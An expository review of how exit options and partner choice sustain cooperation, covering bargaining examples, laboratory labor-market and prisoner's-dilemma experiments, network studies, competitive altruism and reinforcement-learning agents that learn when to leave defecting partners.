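Suppose A could get 2 a round elsewhere and B only 1. If they earn 2 each together, A has nothing to lose by cheating, while B would lose 1 a round if A left. If B instead pays A 0.5 at the start of every round, A gets 2.5 and B gets 1.5, so each earns a premium of 0.5 over its outside option. Cooperation can therefore continue when outside options are unequal, but on terms that favor the agent with the better one. Once the two outside options add up to more than 3.5, no division of the 4 they earn together is enough to sustain cooperation.

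Some researchers trace the human sense of fairness to this kind of bargaining. According to *Free to choose*, Baumard, André and Sperber proposed that the freedom to change partners favored people who reject exploitative offers and attract partners by sharing in proportion. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* concludes that in a biological market, the other encounters open to each individual determine these proportions. An individual who contributes more can expect more elsewhere, so its partner has to give it more. But an individual may also have good alternatives merely because its kind is scarce, and then its larger share has little to do with what it contributes.

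B's payment also stops working if A can replace B immediately and every other seller offers the same 0.5. A's outside option then rises to 2.5 too, and the premium disappears, just as it does when all firms raise their wages. To restore the premium, B has to make continuing a relationship better than starting a new one, for example by charging new clients an extra 1.25 in the first round and splitting the gains equally from then on. This fee, like the useless gift of the same size, leaves a client with 1.75 a round whether it stays honest or cheats and moves on.

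Unlike the gift, the fee can be real money if B has to wait long enough for its next client. That poor outside option makes it safe for A to pay in advance. If B waits two rounds, it earns about 1.61 a round by working honestly and 1.42 by taking each client's fee and then cheating. If B waits only one round, it earns 1.88 by working honestly and 2.13 by cheating, so A shouldn't pay the fee.

### Laboratory labor markets

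*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) studied a market in which jobs were scarce, with seven firms and ten workers. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) compared it with one in which workers were scarce, with ten firms and seven workers. Students in Zurich played these roles for 15 periods, under instructions worded in terms of buyers, sellers and quality.

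Firms offered wages of up to 100 and asked for an effort level between 1 and 10. They could make each offer to all workers or to one particular worker. Each point of effort was worth 10 to the firm, and the worker's total cost of effort rose from 0 at level 1 to 18 at level 10. After accepting a wage, the worker could choose any effort level, whatever the firm had asked for. In a period without a deal, a worker got 5 and a firm got nothing.

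In the main version of each market, each participant kept the same identification number, so a firm could reward a good worker with another offer or stop dealing with a bad one. In a control version, the numbers changed every period, which made lasting relationships impossible.

| | Scarce jobs | Scarce workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Average wage | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Firm's profit per trade | 29 | 13 |
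| Worker's earnings per trade | 29 | 44 |
| Trades in relationships of six periods or more | 45% | 23% |
| Renewal offers that workers accepted | 98% | 72% |
| Average effort in the control version | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Better outside options weakened relationships without reducing total effort. Firms rewarded good work with renewal offers similarly in both markets, but workers turned down more of these offers when workers were scarce. In 74% of these refusals, the worker accepted another firm's offer that paid at least as much. The difference in the length of relationships is less certain than the table suggests, because there were only five sessions of each kind and they varied widely. The difference in the share of one-off trades was not statistically significant.

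When workers were scarce, firms kept them honest by paying them more than they could easily get elsewhere, the same kind of premium as in the previous example. The average best offer to a current worker was 14.6 points above the average best public offer, compared with 23.5 points when jobs were scarce, so workers' alternatives reduced the premium.

The control version helps explain why effort held up. When lasting relationships were impossible, workers put in 4.9 points of effort if workers were scarce and 3.3 if jobs were scarce. Relationships therefore added about 1.8 points when workers were scarce and 3.6 when jobs were scarce. These estimates are rough because relationships also affected wages. Brown and colleagues attribute the unchanged total effort to reciprocity. Competition for workers raised wages, and many participants repaid a good wage with good work even when they couldn't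 form a lasting relationship. An AI agent that cares only about its own earnings wouldn't do that, so the more relevant result for such agents is that relationships added less effort when workers were scarce.

In the experiments, market power also had less effect on wages when firms had to rely on workers' goodwill. In another control version, where the software enforced the effort level the firm asked for, workers received 22% of the joint earnings when jobs were scarce and 71% when workers were scarce. When workers chose their own effort and could form relationships, the shares were 50% and 77%. Firms could have paid much less when jobs were scarce, but workers put in little effort for low wages.

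The threat of losing a job works only if employers carry it out. *When No Bad Deed Goes Punished* compares labor experiments in Ghana and the UK and reports that introducing competition or reputation didn't significantly raise workers' effort. It concludes that in some places, people don't strategically punish shirkers in repeated work relationships. The Zurich results may therefore depend on a habit of punishing shirkers that other groups of people or AI agents lack.

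### Do people respond to their partners' options?

If partners can easily leave, it makes sense to treat them well and to be careful about punishing them. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) looked for this pattern among 1,039 people in the United States and Japan. One player could send up to 100 points to a partner, who received triple the amount sent and decided how much to return. The sender could then spend 10 points to take 30 from the partner, up to a limit of 150. Participants played both roles with a program they believed was another person.

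In an experiment by Arai and colleagues, half the participants knew from the start that they could change partners after two rounds, and the others knew they couldn't. After the game, everyone rated how easily people around them could form new relationships and leave unsatisfying ones. The researchers focused on first rounds, before a partner's behavior could influence the results.

Participants who thought others had many alternatives punished less. In Japan, they also returned more points, whether or not partners could change. Among Americans, this link appeared only when partners could change, as one would expect if people adjust their generosity to the risk of losing a partner.

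However, the evidence for a causal effect is weak. Telling participants that they could switch had no overall effect on how much they returned or punished. The main results concern beliefs participants already held, and people who see others as mobile may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust strangers. Participants also played for points worth only imaginary money.

Caution about punishing was justified in this game. Other things being equal, participants' odds of wanting a new partner were about three times as high if their current partner had punished them. The reaction was strongest among those who had returned 40% of the tripled points, which left both sides with almost equal totals. In this group, 73% of those punished wanted to leave, compared with 33% of those not punished. Where partners have good outside options, an agent that attempts partner control can lose a relationship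 worth keeping.

### When search is almost free

A software agent may be able to find a new partner in seconds. If each round of the running example is a one-hour job, the wait that keeps agents honest is about 43 minutes, so a one-second search provides almost none of that deterrent.

Faster search also helps victims replace a cheat sooner, but it helps cheats more because they search more often. An honest agent with honest partners needs a new partner every five rounds on average, while a defect-and-run agent needs one every round. Cutting the wait for a new partner from one round to zero raises the honest agent's average payoff per round from 1.67 to 2.00 and the cheat's from 1.50 to 3.00.

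Victims' ability to leave matters more once cheats are common. Suppose search is instant and there are only two kinds of agent. Honest agents cooperate from the first round and leave after a defection, while cheats defect once and then leave. When cheats make up half the matching pool, a cheat is equally likely to get 3 or 0 each round, so it averages 1.5. An honest agent is equally likely to lose 1 in a single round with a cheat or earn 10 over five rounds with another honest agent. One match of each kind gives it 9 over six rounds, which is also an average of 1.5.

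Assortment lets honest agents do better than cheats if the cheats' share of the pool rises a little above half, but cheats do better again if it falls below half. The market therefore settles with cheats making up half the pool but only a quarter of all agents, since most honest agents are in relationships. Honesty would die out only if cheats made up more than five-sixths of the pool.

Cooperation thus survives instant search in this case, but every agent, including the cheats, earns only 1.5 a round. If they all had to wait one round for a new partner, none would gain by cheating and each would earn 1.67.

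This balance is fragile, because agents that defect in the first round, then stay and cooperate only with partners who also defected, would earn more than either kind. As these agents spread, every relationship again starts with low payoffs, and honest agents earn 1.60 even when search is instant.

The technical setup work needed with a new partner could serve the same purpose. If two new partners have to learn each other's data formats, and this lowers each one's payoff by at least 1.25, cheating and moving on is no longer profitable. Common standards would spare honest agents this work, but they would also remove the deterrent.

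## What happens when people can choose and drop their partners?

In the models described so far, honest agents always leave a partner who cheats, and cheaters always leave after cheating a partner. People are less consistent. Some forgive cheaters, and others don't bother to leave. Experiments played for real money show how much cooperation an exit option produces among such players. The results also depend on whether players can see a stranger's past behavior.

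### Exit without information

In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016), Zhang, Fan and colleagues had 264 students in Beijing play at least 65 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1. The students knew nothing about a new partner's past. In three exit groups, either partner could end the relationship after any round, and pairs who both wanted to stay had a 5/6 chance of continuing. Everyone without a partner got a new one at random for the next round.

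In one comparison group, partners couldn't leave each other, and pairs split up only at random, again with probability 1/6. In another, everyone got a new partner every round.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | Partners can't leave | Partners can leave | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 rounds analysed | 72% | 56% | 32% |
| Rounds 1–10 | 64% | 56% | 39% |
| Rounds 51–60 | 80% | 58% | 28% |

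The exit option raised cooperation by 24 percentage points compared with constant reshuffling, but players who couldn't leave their partners cooperated even more. This fits the theory that partners who are stuck with each other can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate, but not the simulations by Graser and colleagues, in which the exit option never lowered cooperation. A possible reason is that much of the benefit in those simulations came from escaping long spells of universal defection. The students who couldn't leave began at 64% cooperation and had no such spell to escape.

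The gap between 72% and 56% is uncertain because each comparison condition had only one group. Players in a group influence one another, so a good or bad start can affect everyone's choices for the rest of the session.

To explain why cooperation in the exit groups hardly changed, Zhang and colleagues modelled a population in which cooperators and defectors alike leave anyone who defects. This is the mixed market that arose earlier when search was instant, where defectors lose their advantage once they become common. Both types can persist in it, provided that

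1 − δ < (b − c)² / (b + c)².

With b = 3 and c = 1, the right side is 1/4, so a willing pair must expect more than four rounds together. The students could expect six, and for six rounds the model predicts a population with 82% cooperators. It also predicts that cooperation dies out if cooperators start as less than about 18% of the population.

Actual cooperation fell well short of 82%, at least partly because people often stayed with defectors. They stayed 53% of the time after a partner defected, compared with 92% of the time after a partner cooperated. Zhang and colleagues still classify 85% of players as following Out-for-Tat, but their test requires only that a player leave defectors significantly more often than cooperators.

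It is also unclear how long the coexistence would last. The model's stability argument covers only players who always cooperate or always defect. As in the earlier mixed market, a player who defects at first, then stays and cooperates with a partner who also defected at first, would earn more than either type. Forty minutes of play may be too short for people to discover this strategy.

### Networks with visible histories

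*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) studied players who each had several partners and whose cooperation benefited all those partners equally. Cooperation stayed high only when players could change their links to each other frequently. It declined when the links were fixed, changed at random every round, or could be changed by players only occasionally. Players tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that players who had at first refused to give became twice as eager to cooperate after others excluded them.

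This result suggests that partner choice has no effect below some minimum speed. But Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, found more cooperation when participants could break links after each interaction than when links were fixed. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, note that the two experiments got different results at the same speed, roughly one change of partner per round, and that both found small effects. In both experiments, chance determined which links a player could change, so a player who wanted to drop a particular defector might have to wait.

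Wang and colleagues ran games in which 24 players could choose their partners. Each player began with five partners and played 12 rounds. A player could drop any partner without that partner's consent and propose a link to anyone, who could refuse. Players could see everyone's choices in up to five previous rounds. Two cooperators earned 4 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 7 while the cooperator lost 1.

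When players could not change partners, cooperation declined during the game. When they could change partners after every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100%, then collapsed near the end. Even one change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, significantly increased cooperation. More frequent changes produced progressively smaller gains.

Updating could still be too slow to matter. When the only chance to change links came after the sixth round, players who could change one link did not cooperate significantly more than those with fixed links. Players who could change three or five links cooperated significantly more in only one of the two starting layouts. Since one change every three rounds did help, the minimum speed suggested by Rand and colleagues probably doesn't apply generally. Wang and colleagues attribute their larger effects to the players'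 freedom to choose and refuse partners, although they didn't test this separately.

The study also had only 108 participants, who filled 2,256 places in 94 games and so played about 21 games each on average. Wang and colleagues adjusted for repeated play and experience, but their results still describe a small pool of practised players.

### Why players rarely dropped defectors

In the original version of Wang and colleagues' game, cooperators ended up linked to each other mainly because they avoided forming new links with defectors, and because defectors proposed fewer links to cooperators than to other defectors. Only 10% of the changes to links were removals, and cooperators still accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed.

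The payoffs explain much of this tolerance. A cooperator with one change to make could drop a defector and save 1, or add another cooperator and gain 4. Defectors had no reason to drop anyone, because even another defector was worth 1 to them. Yet some players kept defectors even after running out of new partners to add. When a few defectors appeared late in the game, many cooperators began to defect instead of dropping them, and cooperation collapsed.

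Wang and colleagues then increased the losses from playing with a defector. A cooperator paired with a defector now lost 5, and two defectors lost 1 each. Players now gained more by dropping a defector than by adding a cooperator, and removals rose to 22% of link changes. In seven of nine trials, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Letting players change all 23 possible links every round produced no appreciable improvement over letting them change five.

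Players may also react to their neighbours differently when links can change. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found that selfishness spread between neighbours in changing networks but cooperation did not. They suggest that someone surrounded by defectors may still cooperate to attract better partners, and that cooperators continue to retaliate against selfishness.

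The comparison with fixed links may overstate how much partner choice adds. Graser and colleagues point out that in several network experiments, including those of Rand and of Wang, players had to treat all their partners alike, so defecting to punish one cheat also harmed every honest partner. Zhang's students had one partner at a time and could retaliate against that partner alone, and those who couldn't leave cooperated more as the game went on. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fehl and colleagues had participants play a separate game with each partner and still found more cooperation when links could change.

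Letting people move away from defectors does not always increase cooperation. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports an experiment in which people could move around a grid and play with whoever was nearby. Movement had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edges grew tired of being cheated. Moving away from a defector on a grid may also mean leaving cooperative neighbours behind, whereas players in Wang's networks could drop one partner and keep the rest.

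None of these repeated games varied the exit option and visible histories independently. Zhang's 56% is therefore the clearest measure of exit alone. The higher figures in Wang's networks reflect exit combined with public records, free choice of new partners and the chance to have many partners at once.

### Competing to look generous

A visible history also gives people a reason to do more than avoid cheating. If clients prefer the most generous supplier, being honest may not be enough to get chosen. Roberts (1998) called this competitive altruism, and Hammerstein and Noë describe it as trying to be the "best Samaritan."

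Suppose two sellers want agent A's regular business. With δ = 0.8, an honest relationship brings a seller 10 in total. Each seller can do some free work first, and A picks the one that does more. If outdoing its rival raises a seller's chance of getting the business from one half to certainty, the seller has reason to do so as long as the extra work costs it no more than 5.

This competition works only if A can see the free work. *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (2006) reports two laboratory studies in which contributions to a group were public. The most generous members gained the highest status, and others most often preferred them as partners.

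The sellers must also differ in a way that matters to A, and their free work must reveal the difference. A seller that plans to skip the checks gets 3 before A notices and leaves, while an honest one can expect 10, so free work costing 4 is worthwhile only for the honest seller. If A notices a skipped check only one time in four, a cheat can expect 7.5, so the free work must cost more than that to deter cheats. If A notices less than one time in eight, a cheat can expect more than 10, and any free work that is worthwhile for an honest seller is also worthwhile for a cheat.

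Finally, being picked has to be worth what it takes to get picked. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested whether people give more when someone may pick them. According to the summary in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two adults could each donate up to $10, which the experimenters doubled. A newcomer then played with one of them. In one condition, the newcomer knew what each had donated and could choose between them. In the other two, chance decided the partner, and the newcomer knew the donations in only one of those conditions.

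Barclay and Willer found that people donated more when a newcomer could choose a partner, and that the most generous attracted more partners. Newcomers also saw the donations in one of the conditions where partners were assigned at random, so an audience alone doesn't explain the increase. People became more sceptical of generosity when there was more to gain by faking it.

A larger experiment did not reproduce the extra effect of choice. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, recruited 2,253 people online. Of these, 902 had 50 cents each and could spend up to 45 responding to an unfair split of money between other people. Some could compensate the victim, and others could punish the person who made the split. A bystander later had 30 cents to entrust to one of them. The experimenters tripled whatever the bystander sent,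 and the recipient decided how much to return.

People spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would learn what they had done, and about 8 cents more when the bystander could also choose between two candidates. The 3-cent difference was not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with an effect of several cents. About a third of those who could spend money misunderstood some part of their incentives, but excluding them didn't change the result much.

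Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the reward for selection was too uncertain. In the earlier experiment, anyone who was picked received new money to play with, whereas here they received only what the bystander chose to send, which could be nothing. If they are right, suppliers will compete in generosity for a guaranteed contract but not for a possible one.

The bystanders preferred generous candidates. When two candidates had spent different amounts on helping, 63 of 65 bystanders picked the one who had spent more, compared with 36 of 56 when the spending was on punishment. They were right to, because people who spent more on others also returned a larger share of the money entrusted to them. People who spent nothing on helping were less trustworthy than people who spent nothing on punishing.

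Competition can also arise without much thought about reputation. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues let two chimpanzees offer grapes to a third, which could accept only one offer. With a rival, a chimpanzee had a 57% chance of offering more at the end of a session than at the start, compared with 37% without one, but chimpanzees offered no more in total when they had a rival. They were more likely to raise an offer after a rejection than after an acceptance, and this simple rule could produce much of the bidding.

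Offers of grapes benefit the chooser directly, but displays of generosity may not. A supplier might answer questions on a public forum to impress future clients while neglecting checks that its current client can't see. The 2025 model discussed earlier predicts this, since partner choice in it usually raised visible help and lowered hidden help. The experiments on competitive altruism measured only visible giving, so they can't show whether people cut back elsewhere. However, helping was linked to trustworthiness in Batistoni's experiment, which suggests that such displays can sometimes signal a trustworthy partner.

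### Which results carry over to software agents?

The effects of incentives are the most likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent that can set up only a few new relationships at a time must choose, as Wang's players did, between dropping a bad partner and adding a good one. It should keep a mildly dishonest supplier if its effort would do more good finding another client. The collapse near the end of the game may also recur, since an agent that knows when its developer will retire it has little reason to protect its relationships on its last day.

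AI agents need not share people's reluctance to leave, because a developer can program an agent to leave after every defection. In Zhang's model, a population in which everyone follows this rule supports 82% cooperation. But people's reluctance also limited cheating, since players who had just cheated a cooperator chose to leave only 35% of the time, and so few of them consistently defected and ran. A developer could program an agent to do so every time.

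Some of the human response to partner choice may be emotional. In the dice experiment by Martin and Cushman, 14 of 27 Rollers picked the fair die when their partner could drop them, compared with 5 of 28 when their partner could add to or subtract from their earnings. Losing a partner cost a Roller no money. People may dislike rejection, or the prospect of rewards and penalties, which took effect only one time in twelve, may have weakened their own wish to be fair. Neither explanation would apply to an agent that cares only about its earnings.

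In the network experiments, letting people change partners may lead selfish people to cooperate strategically, or it may mainly help prosocial people find one another. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) sorted participants into egoists and prosocial people before the game to separate these explanations. They expected the ability to change partners to increase cooperation only among prosocial people. If they are right, results from mixed groups overstate how much the same rules would increase cooperation among purely self-interested agents.

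The network experiments also gave each player one lasting identity, and the software recorded every choice correctly, so nobody could defect and then return as a newcomer with a clean record. Where agents can easily change names, a new partner's history is a poor guide to its behavior, and Zhang's experiment, in which nobody had a visible history, is the closer comparison.

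## Do learning agents discover how to use the exit option?

In most of the models so far, the agents' strategies came from a modeller or from mutation. Software agents can also learn strategies through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favors those that earned high rewards. Most of the agents described here use a version called Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total it will earn if it takes a given action in a given situation. Suppose B's estimate for cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated is 40, and B then earns 60 over the remaining rounds. With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate moves a twentieth of the way toward 60, to 41. B usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries another, since it can't learn that leaving a cheat earns it more without ever leaving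 one. Training takes thousands or millions of episodes, each a series of rounds (often 20).

These agents earn only the game's payoffs, with no bonus for cooperating. Their partners are also learning, so the value of leaving keeps shifting as agents in the pool change their behavior.

### Choosing partners by their last move

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained 20 agents on the running example with 1 added to every payoff. Before each round, every agent saw how each of the others had played in its last game and picked one as a partner. The chosen agent could not refuse.

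At first the agents chose partners with almost no regard for their past behavior, so cooperating did not attract more partners, and nearly all the agents defected. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to choose agents that had just cooperated and defect against them. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents played Tit for Tat, so defectors faced retaliation more often. After about 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation. Agents that were instead paired at random learned to defect and never stopped.

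An agent that defected to punish a cheat looked like a cheat itself, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. Image scoring has the same weakness. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and for a time earned the most, although they relied on the retaliators to keep cheating unprofitable.

A record of one move is also easy to exploit. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that an agent could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then take advantage of that partner. The earlier experiment did not explore this possibility.

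In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) gave agents an exit option instead of a free choice of partner. The 20 agents started in random pairs, and before each round either partner could leave and get a random replacement. An agent earned 5 by cheating a cooperator, 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 0 when cheated. Each agent had to learn when to cooperate and when to leave.

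The agents learned Out-for-Tat well before they learned Tit for Tat. An agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whether it plans to cooperate or cheat, and it loses nothing by leaving a defector, so both cooperators and cheats have reason to adopt the rule. Once Out-for-Tat was common, cheats could no longer keep exploiting the same victim, and cooperators could find each other and stay together. Cooperation then rose to nearly 80% after 100,000 episodes and about 85% after 200,000. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, defection declined sooner, but cooperation ended at a similar level.

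These agents could see the last move of any partner, including a new one. If an agent defected and then left, its next partner could see that defection. The exit option was therefore combined with a small amount of reputation, which makes defect-and-run much less attractive.

### Why some agents stay with defectors

Agents don't always keep to Out-for-Tat after learning it. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024) simulated a network of 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbours each. The agents learned when to cut a link through reinforcement learning, but decided whether to cooperate by copying neighbours who earned more. Leung and colleagues varied how often agents reconsidered their links relative to how often they copied each other.

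When links changed fast enough, cooperation took over completely, even in a game where b was only twice c. When links changed slowly, defectors won. In both cases, over 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat early in the simulation. Where defection then spread, some switched to what the paper calls loyalty, a rule of never leaving anybody, because a replacement would probably defect too.

These simulations show that widespread defection produces loyalty. There is also some evidence that loyalty hinders cooperation, as the title suggests. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat, cooperation took over at slower rates of link change than when agents had to learn the rule. But when links changed very fast under the imposed rule, cooperators cut off defectors so thoroughly that some defectors ended up in isolated pairs. Agents in the program couldn't drop their only link, so these defectors were stuck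 with each other and had no cooperative neighbour to copy.

### Learning without any shared record

Cooperation is harder to learn when agents know only what others have done to them. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) reused the design in which an agent picks any partner and the partner can't refuse. When agents remembered only their own experiences, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose above 40% when the chosen agent also updated its view of whom to pick, and above 90% when one randomly selected bystander also saw each game.

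The design put victims at a disadvantage, so this result may not show that learning agents need reputation. A cheat could choose a partner that had never met it, and that partner had to play. Agents also could not learn to be cautious with strangers in particular, because their choice to cooperate or defect depended only on whether their record of the partner's last move showed cooperation or defection.

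In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed both restrictions and gave agents no information about a new partner. Again, 20 Q-learning agents played episodes of 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They met at random, and either partner could leave after any round. Each agent learned one rule for its first round with a partner and another for later rounds, when it could respond to the partner's last move. It also learned separate rules for leaving after the first round and after later ones. Its whole strategy consisted of 14 estimates, one for each of two actions in seven situations.

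The agents went through five phases:

| Episodes | With a new partner | From the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents learn to defect, then either stay or leave only if the partner cooperated | No settled behavior, with some shift toward defection |
| 100–10,000 | Little change | More defection; agents leave defectors or leave everyone |
| 10,000–100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the most common rule for leaving |
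| 100,000–1 million | Little change | Tit for Tat and constant cooperation replace constant defection |
| Over 1 million | Agents mostly defect, then stay | Agents mostly cooperate; they leave defectors or always stay |

The share of games with mutual cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes and stayed near that level. When agents could not influence whom they met, they quickly learned to defect.

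The agents learned a trust-building phase that nobody had programmed, without working out why an equilibrium requires one. Defecting on a stranger was advantageous because the stranger could not react until the next round. Once nearly every agent did this, leaving after the first round only led to another defection, so agents learned to stay. Staying gave them a second round in which they could respond to each other, and Out-for-Tat then made it worthwhile to be a partner that others kept. Tolerating a bad first round allowed relationships to form here, although never leaving is harmful when defectors dominate a network.

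Some agents learned the reverse of Out-for-Tat. After the first round, they left a partner that had cooperated and stayed with one that had defected. This is defect-and-run, the minority's strategy in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's mixed equilibrium, but used only against cooperators.

Tit for Tat alone could not have ended the opening phase, because two agents that follow it keep defecting after a mutual defection. One of them has to cooperate first, either because it always cooperates from the second round or because it is experimenting. This helps explain why the final population contained a mixture of the two rules.

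### Was one round of defection enough?

With these payoffs, one opening round of defection should not deter cheating. Cheating a cooperator gains 2 (5 instead of 3), but starting again with someone new loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3), so a cheat would break even at best. Any chance that the old relationship was about to end anyway would make cheating the better choice. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that no cooperative equilibrium of this length exists when two players simply restart after a defection.

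They explain the cooperation by what happens to an agent that leaves its partner. It enters a pool that many cooperators have already left, so it can't count on finding a partner like the one it had. In a simulation they examined in detail, the cooperators had paired off by five million episodes, and the remaining defectors could exploit only one another. A pool with few cooperators makes starting over less valuable, as short-sighted members do in Ghosh and Ray's model.

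This protection may be fragile. An agent that defected twice on each partner and then left would earn 1 in the first round and, if the partner cooperated in the second, 5 in that round. Its average of 3 would be slightly higher than that of honest agents, who also earn 1 in some opening rounds. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only while cheats often fail to find cooperators, and it could become profitable again if many honest agents joined.

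Russell and colleagues also let agents learn separate rules for the first round, the second round and all later rounds. Most agents then defected in the first two rounds and cooperated only from the third. Mutual cooperation was about 60% after 10 million episodes. Russell and colleagues attribute the lower figure to complexity, because agents that have more possible strategies and frequently change partners have trouble telling which strategies work well in the long run.

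A simpler explanation for much of the difference may be that the agents with more freedom defected for two rounds with each new partner instead of one. In the version with two rules, about a quarter of agents still changed partners each round. If a quarter of pairs split up each round, 75% of pairs are past their first round at any time and 56% are past their second, which is close to the observed 75% and 60%. In theory, a second round of defection also makes the deterrent work if a pair has at least a 62% chance of staying together each round. The agents with more freedom may therefore have reached a safer arrangement with lower payoffs.

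### When does partner choice reward cooperation?

Simulations can show that agents learn to cooperate without showing why. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) derived an answer for a simpler kind of learner. A policy-gradient agent adjusts its probability of cooperating according to the rewards that follow each action, without keeping a table of estimates.

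In this model, each agent cooperates at a single rate with every partner in every round, so it cannot retaliate. The researchers impose the rule that a pair stays together only if both cooperated, as happens when both partners follow Out-for-Tat. The payoffs are those of the running example with c added to each, which doesn't affect the incentives.

In an episode of two rounds, an agent that cooperates gives up c in each round, or 2c in total. Cooperating in the first round may let it keep a cooperative partner, but cooperating in the second brings nothing in return because the episode then ends.

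Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. An agent that defects in the first round gets a random new partner, which cooperates with probability 0.5. If the agent cooperates instead, its partner also cooperates with probability 0.5. In that case the agent keeps its partner, which is probably the more cooperative type and will cooperate again with probability 0.82. Otherwise it gets a random new partner. The chance that a first-round cooperator's partner cooperates in the second round is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66.

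The improvement from 0.50 to 0.66 is exactly the variance of cooperation rates in the population, a measure of how widely the rates are spread around their average. This holds for any population. The total incentive to cooperate is therefore

b·Var − 2c,

where Var is the variance. In this population Var = 0.16, so cooperation pays only if b is more than 12.5 times c. In the running example b is only three times c, and these agents would learn to defect.

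The variance of rates between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. Even then, b/4 must exceed 2c, so b must be greater than 8c. Russell and colleagues state that b > 4c is necessary for two rounds, which is true but too weak. If b = 6c, for example, the incentive is at most 1.5c − 2c = −0.5c. The figure 4c would follow if cooperation had to recover c instead of 2c.

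### Why longer episodes help

In a longer episode, every round except the last offers a chance to secure a better partner for the next one. In the proof that Russell and colleagues give for an episode of H rounds, the incentive is at least

(H − 1)(b·Var − c) − c.

With two rounds this is again b·Var − 2c. As H grows, the final round matters less and the requirement approaches b·Var > c. The following values of b are enough to make cooperation pay:

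| Rounds in the episode | Var = 0.16 | Var = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5c | 8c |
| 5 | 7.8c | 5c |
| 20 | 6.6c | 4.2c |
| Very many | 6.25c | 4c |

So 4c is the limit for very long episodes in the most varied population, which may be why it appears in the discussion of two rounds.

For episodes of more than two rounds, the table's requirement is stricter than necessary, because it counts only the benefit in the next round, and a good partner may stay much longer. Suppose half the population always cooperates, half never does, and the episode is very long. For an agent that cooperates half the time, each act of cooperation earns it about 0.44b in later rounds, so b > 2.25c is enough. The running example meets this condition, although it falls far short of the two-round one.

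### Why identical agents can't start cooperating this way

If all agents cooperate at the same rate, the variance is zero and the incentive is −2c. This holds whether the rate is 10% or 90%, because the partner a selective agent keeps is no better than the one it would get by leaving.

Russell and colleagues attribute the emergence of cooperation among agents that start out identical to chance differences in their experiences. A high learning rate makes each experience change an agent's behavior more, so the agents come to behave differently. In simulations where every agent began by cooperating half the time, raising the learning rate was enough for a group of cooperators to form.

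Chance also matters when agents differ from the start. In the main simulations, 1,000 agents played two-round episodes with b = 3 and c = 0.1, so the formula requires a variance above 0.067. The starting distribution had a variance of 0.05, yet groups of cooperators and defectors both emerged. The formula describes the average push on learning agents, and random variation in their experience can outweigh it. The payoffs were also very favorable to cooperation, with b thirty times c.

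Without such randomness, learning could not lead to full cooperation either. As more agents approach 100% cooperation, they become alike again, and the incentive disappears once the variance falls to 2c/b.

A market in which every agent is a copy of the same program could face this problem. But the variance condition applies to agents with a single rate of cooperation, and copies can avoid the problem by treating new and established partners differently. In a population of only c₁ agents, which defect in the first round with each partner and cooperate afterwards, leaving lowers an agent's payoff even though everyone has the same strategy.

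### Keeping defectors together

Over two rounds, the opposite rule for leaving works just as well as Out-for-Tat. Suppose pairs stay together only if both agents defected, and everyone else gets a new partner. In the population with cooperation rates of 90% and 10%, an agent that cooperates in the first round then gets a random partner, which cooperates with probability 0.50. An agent that defects may be stuck with another defector, so its second-round partner cooperates with probability only 0.34. The difference is 0.16, the same as under Out-for-Tat, but it arises because defectors get worse partners than average rather than because cooperators get better ones.

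The two rules give the same incentive, but payoffs differ because agents meet more cooperation under Out-for-Tat. In longer episodes, the incentives also differ. Out-for-Tat adds most to the incentive of agents that already cooperate often, because they can keep a good partner for many rounds. The opposite rule adds most to the incentive of frequent defectors, which would otherwise stay with each other.

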